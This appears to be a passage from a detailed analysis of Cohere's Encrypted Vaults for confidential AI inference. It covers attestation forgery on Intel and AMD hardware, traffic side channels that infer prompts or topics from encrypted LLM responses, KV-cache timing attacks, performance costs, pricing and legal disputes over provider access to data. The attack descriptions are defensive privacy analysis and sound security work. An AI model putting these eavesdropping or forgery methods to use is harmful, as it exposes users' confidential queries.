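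An outsider would find it hard to intercept the connection, because they would normally have to get past TLS as well, but someone who controlled Cohere's load balancer could do it much more easily. This makes the forged report a bigger problem for Cohere's claim than the interposer in Azure. A dishonest Cohere employee would need an Intel server, some second-hand equipment and access to a GPU, but no help from Microsoft.

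AMD's attestation is harder to attack this way because AMD's security processor signs the reports. Intel's attestation key passes through ordinary memory, where an interposer can observe it. Chuang and colleagues don't report stealing AMD's key.

BadFuse could let an attacker forge a report, though only from a Milan chip. The proxy's nonce would not prevent this, because the attacker could sign a new report that included it. The minimum firmware version would not prevent it either. The bank would be safe from this attack if the policy rejected Milan chips, whichever chips Azure uses. Fabricked and Mior can also produce forged reports, but a sufficiently strict firmware rule should exclude the machines they work on.

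On Azure, the attacker would also have to imitate Microsoft's virtual TPM. They could use a forged AMD report to make a fake TPM look genuine, unless the proxy separately checks that the TPM's keys came from Microsoft. The proxy should also refuse an Intel token from a vault that is meant to run on AMD, because otherwise the attacker could forge whichever is easier.

### Proving who manages the machine

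Most of these forgeries depend on the proxy accepting any genuine chip, wherever it is. They would be much harder if the proxy also checked evidence of who manages the machine.

Every Intel or AMD server processor that supports these TEEs has a unique identifier. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that an organisation such as Microsoft sign a certificate for each processor it manages. The proxy would then check that the identifier in the attestation evidence matched one of those certificates.

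A stolen key alone wouldn't pass this extra check. The chipmaker's certificate ties the key to its processor, so a key from the attacker's server would trace back to a processor that Microsoft had never certified. In Sakurai's tests, the check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX.

Other systems have similar aims:

- AMD can give registered cloud providers a special signing key, which shows that a report came from that provider's machines.
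- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a statement about its Intel machines.
- Data Center Execution Assurance links the TEE to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. Reading the TPM takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their physical locations. Adding a machine requires costly checks, such as a visit by members, and a majority vote.

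For the bank, who signs the certificates matters more than the format. Cohere could sign them for its vaults' processors, but a dishonest employee who could forge a report might also be able to get a certificate for the wrong machine. Microsoft would be a better choice because it runs the data centres and doesn't run Cohere's load balancer.

Even then, a certificate from Microsoft would not protect against an interposer inside Azure. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. A key stolen from one certified Azure server would also pass the check until Microsoft or the chipmaker revoked it.

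The bank would therefore have to trust Microsoft to guard its buildings and keep an accurate list, although Cohere says customers don't have to trust the cloud provider. Chuang and colleagues similarly advise TEE users that they "must ensure they trust their cloud". Trusting Microsoft with these two tasks is still better than trusting its administrators not to look at the loan files.

This kind of certificate also wouldn't prove which country the server is in unless Microsoft included the location and kept it up to date.

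## What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides a message's contents but not its size or timing, so an observer can learn something about the bank's loans without attacking any hardware. Researchers have used message size and timing to work out what people were asking other AI services.

### What stays visible outside the vault

The model's name and other routing headers stay visible outside the TEE, as do the timing and size of messages, how long replies take, the vault's throughput and how busy its hardware is. Cohere wrote in its August FAQ that none of this exposes the contents of prompts or responses, but it also listed traffic patterns among the remaining risks. An observer couldn't use this information to decrypt a loan file, but might correctly guess from it that the bank is investigating a customer for fraud, which is also confidential.

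The bank's internet provider can see the size and timing of the traffic, but TLS normally hides the headers from it. Cohere's load balancer reads the headers and can detect where each request begins and ends. Cohere can therefore observe more about the traffic than most outsiders can, even though the vault is supposed to keep Cohere out.

### Why streamed answers leak

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many services stream the reply, sending each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading.

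If each token travels in its own packet, an eavesdropper can measure its length, because modern encryption adds only a fixed number of bytes:

size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + constant

Suppose the constant is 100 bytes, and the vault replies either "The loan meets our rules" or "The loan breaks two rules". Both replies have five tokens, and every token after the first includes the space before it.

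| How the vault sends the reply | Packet sizes for "meets our" | Packet sizes for "breaks two" |
|---|---|---|
| One token per packet | 103, 105, 106, 104, 106 | 103, 105, 107, 104, 106 |
| One token per packet, each padded to 16 bytes | 116, 116, 116, 116, 116 | 116, 116, 116, 116, 116 |
| All five tokens in one packet | 124 | 125 |
| All five tokens in one packet, padded to 32 bytes | 132 | 132 |

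In the first row, an observer who knew the two possible replies could tell them apart by the third packet. Padding removes this difference, but the observer can still count five tokens. Grouping hides the individual lengths but leaves a difference of one byte in the total, so it works best with padding.

Real replies are much longer and could say almost anything. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn sequences of token lengths into likely sentences. They trained it on the target assistant's writing style and gave it context from other sentences in the reply. On traffic from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, they accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

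This method should work better on stock phrases than on private details. "Smith" and "Jones" are the same length, as are 52,000 and 87,000, so token lengths alone would not reveal a borrower's name or income.

### Guessing the topic

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering. Their goal was less ambitious than reconstructing text.

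They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, and sent each version 100 times to 28 models from major providers. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. Then they trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into groups, on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, holding back 20 of the 100 wordings for the test.

For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The score combines the share of target conversations that a classifier finds with the share of its flagged conversations that are correct.

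For the same 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one. This projection is much less certain than the main result, and they advise interpreting it conservatively. Even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated questions and none had caused an alarm, the true rate could still be two or three false alarms per 10,000 conversations, which would be enough for false alarms to far outnumber correct ones.

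Compliance staff at a bank may ask about money laundering every day, so rarity would matter less there, but an observer would also learn little from spotting one such question. Questions about a planned merger would be more valuable, but the observer would need realistic examples to train a classifier.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) used a setup closer to a vault's. The researchers ran ten open models on a server with H100 GPUs and recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges. Using only the encrypted replies, their classifiers picked the right category of prompt from six, such as summarising or writing code, 67% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. (The study's abstract gives 77%.) When teams of AI agents worked together, the researchers could watch a single agent and identify which of ten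 kinds of task the team was doing 67% to 78% of the time.

These experiments helped the attacker by providing labelled examples of every category, and Pouryousef and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could separate one exchange from the next. An outsider watching the bank might have to separate many employees' overlapping requests, whereas Cohere's load balancer receives each request separately. Labelled examples would be fairly easy to make, because anyone can download gpt-oss-20b and run it on a rented H100.

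### The defences providers adopted

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and collected all their results before the providers made their fixes. OpenAI and xAI made theirs in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts on Azure. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied.

OpenAI pads streamed replies with a field of random characters by default, according to documentation for one of its programming libraries. Customers who trust their network can turn the padding off to save bandwidth. Mistral added a parameter called "p" for the same purpose as OpenAI's padding, according to the trade site Information Security Buzz.

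The main tests of defences used GPT-4o mini. Adding random padding, sending tokens in groups of five and inserting fake packets each lowered the attack's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, from about 98%. Fake packets also typically doubled or tripled the traffic. But these defences worked unusually poorly on GPT-4o mini. For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques.

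*NetEcho* (2025) examines defences in seven kinds of deployment and finds them ineffective. It reports an average success rate of 95% for its attack, which aims to recover both sides of a conversation. But the paper appeared in October 2025, the same month as Microsoft's fix, so it may not cover every defence now in use.

### Patterns from faster inference

Some techniques for speeding up a model create further patterns in the traffic. In speculative decoding, a faster method guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses all at once. The server can send several tokens together in a larger packet if the guesses are right, but sends only one if the first guess is wrong. The pattern of large and small packets therefore depends on how predictable the text is.

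Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this pattern to identify which of 50 medical questions someone had asked. They first trained a classifier on up to 30 recorded replies to each question. Against a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user, the attack identified the right question 78% of the time at a low temperature setting, which makes repeated replies more alike, and 24% of the time at a high one. Guessing would be right 2% of the time.

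The attack was much weaker when the classifier had not seen the exact question. In tests of three other speculative methods, rewording the questions cut the best accuracy to between 19% and 40%. A loan officer's prompt contains a file that no outsider has seen, so the bank's position is closer to the tests with reworded questions.

Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced the attack to guesswork but made the packets' contents 230 times larger. Cohere's security and API documentation doesn't specify whether vaults use speculative decoding.

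The total time a reply takes can also reveal its approximate length, because the model generates tokens in sequence. *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses this time to estimate the number of tokens in the reply. If the bank's model approves loans in one line but explains refusals at length, an observer might learn the decision from the response time. Turning off speculative decoding or streaming would not prevent this.

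### What dedicated hardware changes

Dedicated hardware does protect the bank from one kind of timing attack. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a bank's lending rules. An inference server can save its intermediate results for that text in a KV cache and reuse them for the next prompt. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), servers with many customers look up saved results by the text alone, regardless of which customer sent it.

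*CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker guesses how another customer's prompt begins, submits the guess, and measures how quickly the first token arrives. A fast first token suggests the guess is right. How well this works depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the hardware and how busy the server is.

A separate cache for each user eliminates these leaks between users, according to *Mirage* (2026), but it gives up the savings from sharing. A vault similarly gives each customer its own inference servers and GPUs, so another Cohere customer can't send guesses to the bank's servers.

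But the bank's own employees share those servers. If the vault caches prompts, someone in marketing might be able to test whether the loans department had recently asked about a particular company. Separate vaults for sensitive departments would prevent this, but the bank would have to pay for more hardware.

Dedicated hardware also makes it easier to tell whose traffic it is. On a shared API, someone watching the provider's end sees many customers' requests mixed together. A vault has its own address and only one customer, so every request to it comes from the bank.

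Some other services, such as OpenGradient's *Private Inference*, use OHTTP with an independent relay to hide the sender. A relay would help the bank much less, because anyone who knew which vault was the bank's could still watch the traffic arriving there.

### Does Cohere hide the pattern?

Most of these experiments concern ordinary encrypted web traffic, and OHTTP could behave differently. Basic OHTTP encrypts the whole reply at once, and the recipient can't decrypt any of it until all of it arrives. This rules out streaming, so an observer sees only the reply's total size and timing.

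*Chunked Oblivious HTTP Messages* (Pauly and Thomson, 2026), a draft internet standard, defines a version of Oblivious HTTP that allows streaming. The sender splits the reply into chunks, encrypts each one separately, and puts an unencrypted length before every chunk except the last. If a vault used this format with one token per chunk, Cohere's load balancer could read the chunk sizes directly. But the sender chooses how much text goes in each chunk, so a vault could group tokens or add padding before encrypting them.

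Cohere hasn't said whether it does either. According to Cohere's November instructions, requests and responses have the same form in an Encrypted Vault as in a Standard Vault, which suggests that streaming works. The instructions don't mention chunked OHTTP, padding or grouping. Cohere says that the open models accept requests in OpenAI's format, but it doesn't say whether the vault supports OpenAI's padding option.

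If the vault sends each token separately without padding, attacks like Whisper Leak would probably work on it too. Web searches up to early December 2026 found no published test, but the bank could run one in an afternoon. A developer could ask the model to stream a short word 100 times and then a long word 100 times, while recording the encrypted packets entering and leaving the proxy. If the packets are larger for the long word, the vault isn't hiding token lengths. If each reply arrives in about 100 separate pieces, the vault isn't grouping tokens.

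The bank could then turn off streaming for loan decisions. The loan officer would wait longer to see the first words, but an observer could no longer measure the size of each token. The bank could also ask the model to keep approvals and refusals to a similar length.

Neither change would hide the size of the loan file on its way to the vault. Pouryousef and colleagues identified the category of prompt 52% of the time from requests alone, mostly because some kinds of prompt are longer than others. The bank could pad every file to one of a few standard sizes, but the model would have to process the extra text. It would be more efficient for Cohere's proxy to add the padding and the vault to remove it before running the model.

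## Speed, price and available models

Padding would slow the vault a little, and so does the hardware protection. In its August FAQ, Cohere calls the slowdown "modest" and gives no figure. In outside tests on the H100, the loss ranged from almost nothing to about a sixth of a model's output, and it was larger still when a machine kept switching between models.

### Where the time goes

To produce each token, the CPU sends the GPU a series of small jobs, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. In confidential mode, the CPU sends these jobs through an encrypted channel, which makes sending each one slower. Nvidia says this is one of two sources of delay, and often the larger one. The other is encrypting the data that moves between the CPU and the GPU.

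Asad and Grunseid measured the first delay for the company Confidential.ai in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Submitting a job to an Nvidia B200 took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. They then ran a small Qwen model on eight requests at once. Each step, which produces one token for every request, took 4.5 milliseconds normally and 6.8 in confidential mode, so the model produced a third fewer tokens per second. About 185 submissions per step, each delayed by about 12 microseconds, would explain almost all of the added time.

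Large batches slow down less because the number of jobs stays roughly the same while each job does more work. If a step for 64 requests normally takes 15 milliseconds, adding the same 2.3 milliseconds would cut output by only 13%.

Software can also reduce the number of submissions by recording the whole series of jobs once and submitting it as one unit. In a synthetic test with about 181 jobs per step, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode without this technique and 1.04 times as long with it.

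The second delay depends on how much data moves and how often. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested several GPUs for Phala Network, the company behind dstack. On an H200, which is similar to the H100, the CPU could send the GPU 55 gigabytes per second normally but only 10 in confidential mode. A loan file is too small for this to matter, since 100 kilobytes of text takes about 10 microseconds even at the slower rate, plus a short setup.

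Loading a model is different, because all its weights have to cross the link. On a newer B300 in confidential mode, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 287 seconds to load with the standard software and about 8 seconds with a loader that Yin and Wang wrote. A vault keeps its model in GPU memory, so this delay occurs only when a replica starts. But if the bank relies on autoscaling, an extra replica for a busy morning could be ready several minutes late.

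Frequent small transfers can also slow inference. Inference software normally copies finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next ones. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for each copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid found that an unmodified version of SGLang, a popular inference program, lost 34% to 39% of its throughput as a result. With patches that moved the waiting elsewhere, a different model on a single GPU typically lost about 1%.

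Yin and Wang give a different main cause for the slowdown. In one B300 test, they traced nearly all of it to 1,138 small copies that each took 44 times as long as normal, and they ruled out job submission. Their test handled 128 requests at once and used different software settings, so each explanation may be right for its own test. Turning off one scheduling option in vLLM, another inference program, raised output in confidential mode from 79% to 91% of the best normal result.

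Cohere's FAQ doesn't mention which inference software the vaults run or how Cohere has configured it, although these choices could matter more to the bank than the chip does.

### Nvidia's 98%

Nvidia reported in 2026 that the performance of confidential inference was "nearly identical (up to 98%)" to that of ordinary inference. It tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, at 8-bit precision on an HGX B300 server with Intel TDX, using SGLang with patches for confidential mode. Prompts were either 1,024 or 8,192 tokens long, and replies were 1,024 tokens. The table gives the output lost per GPU.

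| Requests at once | 1,024-token prompts | 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the 14 results reached 98% of normal output. The average was about 96%, so Nvidia's headline claim reflects nearly the best case.

With short prompts, the loss mostly grew with the batch, whereas the submission delay alone should make it shrink. The loss probably grew because the model ran on several GPUs. Its weights take up about 397 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and a B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory. Confidential mode on these servers also encrypts traffic between GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid found that larger batches don't dilute this overhead the way they dilute the submission delay. A model in an Encrypted Vault avoids this overhead because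 it runs on a single GPU.

### Measurements on the H100

The B300 is from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but Cohere's Encrypted Vaults use the older H100. Several groups have measured the H100 or H200 directly.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), also from Phala Network, reports an early benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 lost 6.9% of its speed when it handled one request at a time, and 3.2% under a full load. A 70-billion-parameter model had no measurable slowdown. But it produced only 2.5 tokens per second, slow enough to hide almost any delay, so the result is weak evidence of how a large model would perform at a useful speed.

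The test in *Confidential LLM Inference* is the closest to Cohere's public beta, because it used a rented Azure machine with an AMD processor and an H100, though that H100 had 94 gigabytes of memory rather than the 80 Cohere lists. The loss was between 4.4% and 7.5%, and shrank with larger batches and longer prompts. The model was Llama 2 7B, which was already old and small by 2025.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work for Anonym, a Mozilla company, found a much larger slowdown in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They used a Google Cloud machine with an 80-gigabyte H100. In confidential mode, Mistral-7B fell from 1,459 tokens per second to 1,239, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 994 to 820. These are losses of 15% and 17% relative to normal speed. The paper reports them as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential speed.

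The confidential machine also reached its limit sooner. With Qwen, it stopped getting faster at 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 for the ordinary machine. At 32 requests, the typical wait for the first token was 21 seconds on the confidential machine and 3 seconds on the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues call this comparison unrepresentative because only the confidential machine was saturated, but loan officers at a busy branch would still notice the delay. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15% to 25% more capacity, then testing with real traffic.

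*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest slowdown. The tests switched one H100 between three models, reloading the weights each time. The ordinary machine handled 45% to 70% more requests than the confidential one. This shouldn't affect the bank much, because each model in an Encrypted Vault has its own GPU.

A loss of 5% to 20% seems a reasonable guess for gpt-oss-20b on an H100, and "modest" fairly describes the lower half of that range. The bank could get a better estimate by running the same prompts through an Encrypted Vault and a Standard Vault, since both offer GPT-OSS models and H100s. That comparison would also include the effect of the client proxy and OHTTP, which none of these tests measured.

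Cohere adds in its FAQ that newer GPUs reduce the performance loss further. Yin and Wang found the reverse with default settings. The same Qwen model lost 11% on an H200 and 21% on the newer B300, because the faster GPU finished its work sooner but still had to wait for the CPU. Newer chips probably help only if the software improves as well.

### What a slowdown costs

If a GPU costs $10 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens per second, or 3.6 million an hour, a million tokens cost $2.78. If confidential mode reduces throughput to a fraction r of that rate and the hourly price stays the same, each token costs 1/r times as much.

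| Test | Output kept (r) | Added cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's headline, B300 | 0.98 | 2% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference*, H100 | 0.925 to 0.956 | 5% to 8% |
| A 10% loss, for comparison | 0.90 | 11% |
| Yin and Wang, H200 with default settings | 0.89 | 13% |
| Wang and colleagues, H100 | 0.83 to 0.85 | 18% to 21% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, H100 switching models | 0.59 to 0.69 | 45% to 70% |

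At r = 0.90, the million tokens would cost $3.09.

The bank pays for whole GPUs, busy or not, so its bill would rise in steps. If its busiest hour needs 3,900 tokens per second, four ordinary GPUs are enough. Four GPUs at 98% of normal speed deliver 3,920, but at 90% they deliver 3,600, so the bank needs a fifth and pays 25% more during that hour. A bank whose single GPU is idle most of the day would pay nothing extra.

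### What Cohere charges

Cohere's statements about the price changed twice between August and November 2026.

On 7 August 2026, Cohere's *Model Vault Encrypted Pricing* described the service as free for "design partners" during the beta. Cohere planned to price it separately from the Standard Vault afterwards because of its special hardware and added protections.

By 16 September, the plan had apparently changed. Govindassamy told Kerner that there was "no additional cost" over the standard service. He qualified this with "As of today", so he wasn't promising the same for later prices.

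Cohere charges for Encrypted Vaults per GPU, per hour, according to its documentation of 16 November. Its most recent statement, the overview of 4 December, gives the same unit for both versions. Cohere doesn't give a dollar rate in the overview and refers readers to its pricing page.

The two rates are most likely still equal, since Govindassamy's comparison is the latest direct one and Cohere hasn't announced a surcharge. But Cohere could charge for both services by the GPU-hour and still set a different hourly rate for each. The bank should ask for both rates in writing before it works out the cost of encryption.

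In August, Cohere's *Standard Vault Pricing* listed hourly rates of $40 for Command A, $57.50 for Command A+, and $4 to $10 for the search models Embed and Rerank. These older rates were per instance, and an instance of a large model may use several GPUs, so they can't be converted into the current GPU-hour rate without knowing how many GPUs each instance used.

### Which models run in an Encrypted Vault

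The table compares Cohere's lists of 16 November, with regions from the December overview.

| | Standard Vault | Encrypted Vault |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's generative models | Command and North families | North Mini Code |
| Cohere's search and document models | Embed, Rerank, Parse, and Compass, which bundles all three | The same |
| Cohere's speech recognition | Cohere Transcribe | The same |
| Customized Cohere models | Yes | Yes |
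| Open model families | Gemma, GPT-OSS, Phi, Qwen, Ministral, Devstral, Leanstral, DeepSeek, GLM, MiMo, Nemotron | Gemma, GPT-OSS, Phi, Qwen, Ministral, Devstral |
| GPUs | Nvidia L4, A100, H100, B200 and GB200; AMD MI300X | One 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 per model |
| Regions | United States, European Union, Canada | United States; the other two "coming soon" |

The models available in an Encrypted Vault are good enough for many jobs. The bank could use Parse to read scanned loan files, Embed and Rerank to find the relevant lending rules, and gpt-oss-20b to write the answer. It can't get a general-purpose text model from Cohere's standard range there, because North Mini Code is for programming.

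The available regions are a bigger obstacle for some Cohere customers. RBC and TD are Canadian banks, and an Encrypted Vault would process their prompts in the United States. The legal consequences of that depend on more than encryption. Cohere gives no date for offering Encrypted Vaults in Canada or the European Union.

### If the bank wants Command A+

Command A+, the most expensive Command model on the August price list, doesn't fit on one H100. The computing vendor Spheron, citing Cohere's release post, says the model has 218 billion parameters and needs at least two H100s or one B200. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 109 gigabytes.

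According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, the direct link between H100s is unprotected, so in confidential mode their traffic has to go through the CPU, which is much slower. Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 can encrypt the link between them, and a single B200 would be enough for Command A+ anyway. Cohere already offers B200s in Standard Vaults, and Asad and Grunseid ran B200s in confidential mode, so running Command A+ in an Encrypted Vault looks technically possible. Cohere says it is adding larger models to Encrypted Vaults but doesn't name Command.

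For now, the bank could run Command A+ in a Standard Vault and rely on Cohere's promise not to look at its prompts. Spheron reports that Cohere has released the model's weights, so the bank could also run it without Cohere, but it would lose the managed service. If it rented a confidential B200 to prevent the cloud provider from reading its prompts, it would also have to set up its own attestation.

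A cheaper compromise would be to send loan files to an open model in an Encrypted Vault and use Command A+ only for work without customer data. The bank should first test whether the open model handles its lending rules well enough, because Command A+ may not be better at that job.

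## Disputes, court orders and misuse: cases that turn on what a provider can see

The bank could avoid the limits of an Encrypted Vault by using a Standard Vault and accepting Cohere's promise not to look at its loan files. Two disputes in September 2026 showed why a business might want more than a promise. Neither involved Cohere, but Kerner argued that the central question in both was whether customers need proof that a vendor can't look at their data.

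### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 on the condition that it would store every prompt and response for at least 30 days. Business customers with zero data retention could keep that arrangement only on older models.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company requires data logs. An attacker can split a job into many harmless-looking requests across several sessions and accounts, and a system that checks each request separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. Some attackers also used login details stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without watching for unusual traffic. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. It still wrote in an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system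 as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that the logging requirement could "pose real risks to our business success".

In mid-September, The Information reported that three large companies had pushed back. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* summarises what each did:

- Palantir pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it would offer the latest model through its own software.
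- Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own Nemotron models for proprietary projects.
- Booz Allen barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work involving proprietary software.

The companies' reasons are second-hand, from people familiar with the matter who spoke to The Information. NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears* reports that none of the three immediately answered Reuters' questions. The companies objected to Anthropic having their data at all, and nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had misused it.

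An Encrypted Vault would meet that objection, because Cohere can't read the prompts and so can't keep a readable log of them. Cohere would also find it harder to change its rules quietly. Anthropic only had to change its terms, but Cohere would have to change the software inside the TEE, which would change the measurements.

However, Palantir wanted a guarantee that nobody could revoke, and hardware doesn't provide one. Cohere could announce that all future vaults will keep logs, and its customers would have to accept that or leave. Similarly, as of 24 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention for a limited time, but Anthropic "may modify or withdraw the arrangement".

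The vault also can't run Fable, which these customers were arguing about. A company willing to use open models can already run them on its own servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that the aerospace company Northrop Grumman does this, with the servers cut off from outside networks. The vault makes most sense for a company that would do the same but doesn't want to manage GPUs.

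A vault would do less for C Spire, a telecoms company in the same report. Its contracts already forbid OpenAI and Anthropic from training on its data, but it worries about the technical usage data they may still collect, such as which applications the models connect to. A vault hides the contents of those connections, but Cohere still receives the model name, timing and traffic volume.

### The mathematician's drafts

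On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had spent about a year on closely related equations as a personal project, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. Buckmaster paid for the computing.

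Buckmaster wrote that they had put all their drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI staff whether the model had seen those sessions, and they said it didn't look up user data. When he asked about training, he got no answer. "I am not accusing anyone of anything," he added, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

OpenAI first answered, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that neither its researchers nor its AI agents saw the pair's work before publication. But it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. De-identifying a draft removes the author's name and similar details but can leave the mathematics intact.

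The next evening OpenAI made a stronger claim, telling the New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system, including through training. That period covers the pair's main result, which they reached on 15 August, but not most of the year's work.

The mathematics partly supports OpenAI. OpenAI's agents proved a different version of the pair's result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster found it suspicious that both teams had pursued solutions with an outside force acting on the fluid, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*. But OpenAI says it assigned every official version of the problem to separate groups of agents, so some would have tried that approach anyway. The drafts probably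 mattered little, if at all, but outsiders can't check because the evidence is in OpenAI's training data.

A provider's technical inability to read users' work would have helped most in this case. If the pair had done all their work in an Encrypted Vault, and the vault had worked as designed, Cohere would have had no drafts to train on and could have said so on the first day without searching its records. Others besides Buckmaster would have benefited. The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* reports that another mathematician, Andreas Thom, raised a similar question about an earlier OpenAI result, and a researcher's assurance didn't settle it.

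Encrypted inference would have been very hard to adopt in practice, though, because the pair would have had to give up both Codex and Claude, either of which could have exposed the drafts. An easier protection might have been available, since users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out of training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Encryption also wouldn't have stopped the rumour that prompted OpenAI to start work on the problem.

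### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court can order a provider to keep data it planned to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other publishers argued that deleted conversations might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete.

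OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order overrode that policy and any deletion request from a user. OpenAI objected, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The parties then agreed to end it, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs after 26 September, except for certain accounts that the publishers had identified, but it had to keep what it had already saved.

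The publishers still had access to conversations after the order ended. In November 2025, Wang told OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

OpenAI said the preservation order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because it stored none of their prompts or responses. A policy of not keeping logs was enough to keep those customers' data out of the order's reach, even though OpenAI's machines handled every prompt in readable form. A TEE would have made a difference only if the court had also ordered OpenAI to start logging their traffic.

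### Does Cohere have anything to hand over?

Cohere's FAQ on Encrypted Vaults covers whether anyone could compel the company to produce a customer's prompts. Cohere says the keys never leave the TEE and the vault stores nothing, so "there is no plaintext for Cohere to produce". It adds that no support or debugging route bypasses the TEE.

For prompts that the vault has already processed, this is probably right, because the following US and Canadian rules cannot make Cohere produce a loan file that no longer exists. In US civil cases, a party has to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". The Stored Communications Act lets investigators demand the contents of communications from providers, usually with a warrant. The CLOUD Act of 2018 extended that duty to data stored abroad, but only if the provider holds or controls it. Canada's general production order, in section 487.014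 of the Criminal Code, covers documents and data in a person's possession or control.

Cohere could still have to hand over account details, the names of the models the bank used, and the timing and size of its requests. The investigators could also go to the bank, which has the original file and perhaps its own log of the model's answers. In most investigations of a borrower, the bank would be the obvious place to start.

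Recorded ciphertext creates a more serious gap. Suppose a court orders Cohere to save the bank's encrypted traffic from Monday onwards. Cohere can't read it. On Wednesday, before the vault has replaced its OHTTP key, Cohere approves a new software release that copies keys out of the TEE. Replicas share their key with others that pass attestation, so an existing replica might give a replica running the new release the key that protects Monday's traffic. Whether this would work depends on how replicas check each other, which Cohere hasn't explained.

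### Orders to change the software

Wednesday's release requires a different kind of legal power, because the court would be asking Cohere to build something rather than hand over something it has.

US law is unsettled on whether a court can order a company to help investigators get past its security. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California used the All Writs Act, a law from 1789, to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused. The government dropped the case the next month after it found another way in, so no appeals court ruled on it. Around the same time, a magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request.

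The federal wiretap law might fit better, because investigators would want future prompts. It lets a judge order a provider to give the technical assistance needed for an interception, with a minimum of interference with the service. In 2003, a federal appeals court ruled that the FBI couldn't make a company eavesdrop through its in-car assistance system, because doing so disabled the service for the customer. A vault that logged prompts would still answer them normally, so Cohere might not have that defence.

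Under section 487.02 of Canada's Criminal Code, a judge who has issued a warrant can order someone to help carry it out. Bill C-2, introduced by the government in June 2025, proposed a much broader power to make electronic service providers build and maintain technical means of access, though providers would not have had to introduce a "systemic vulnerability" into their protections. Cohere is a Canadian company and its Encrypted Vaults run in the United States, so courts in both countries could have jurisdiction over it. The bank's lawyers should therefore check the current status of this proposal and its successors.

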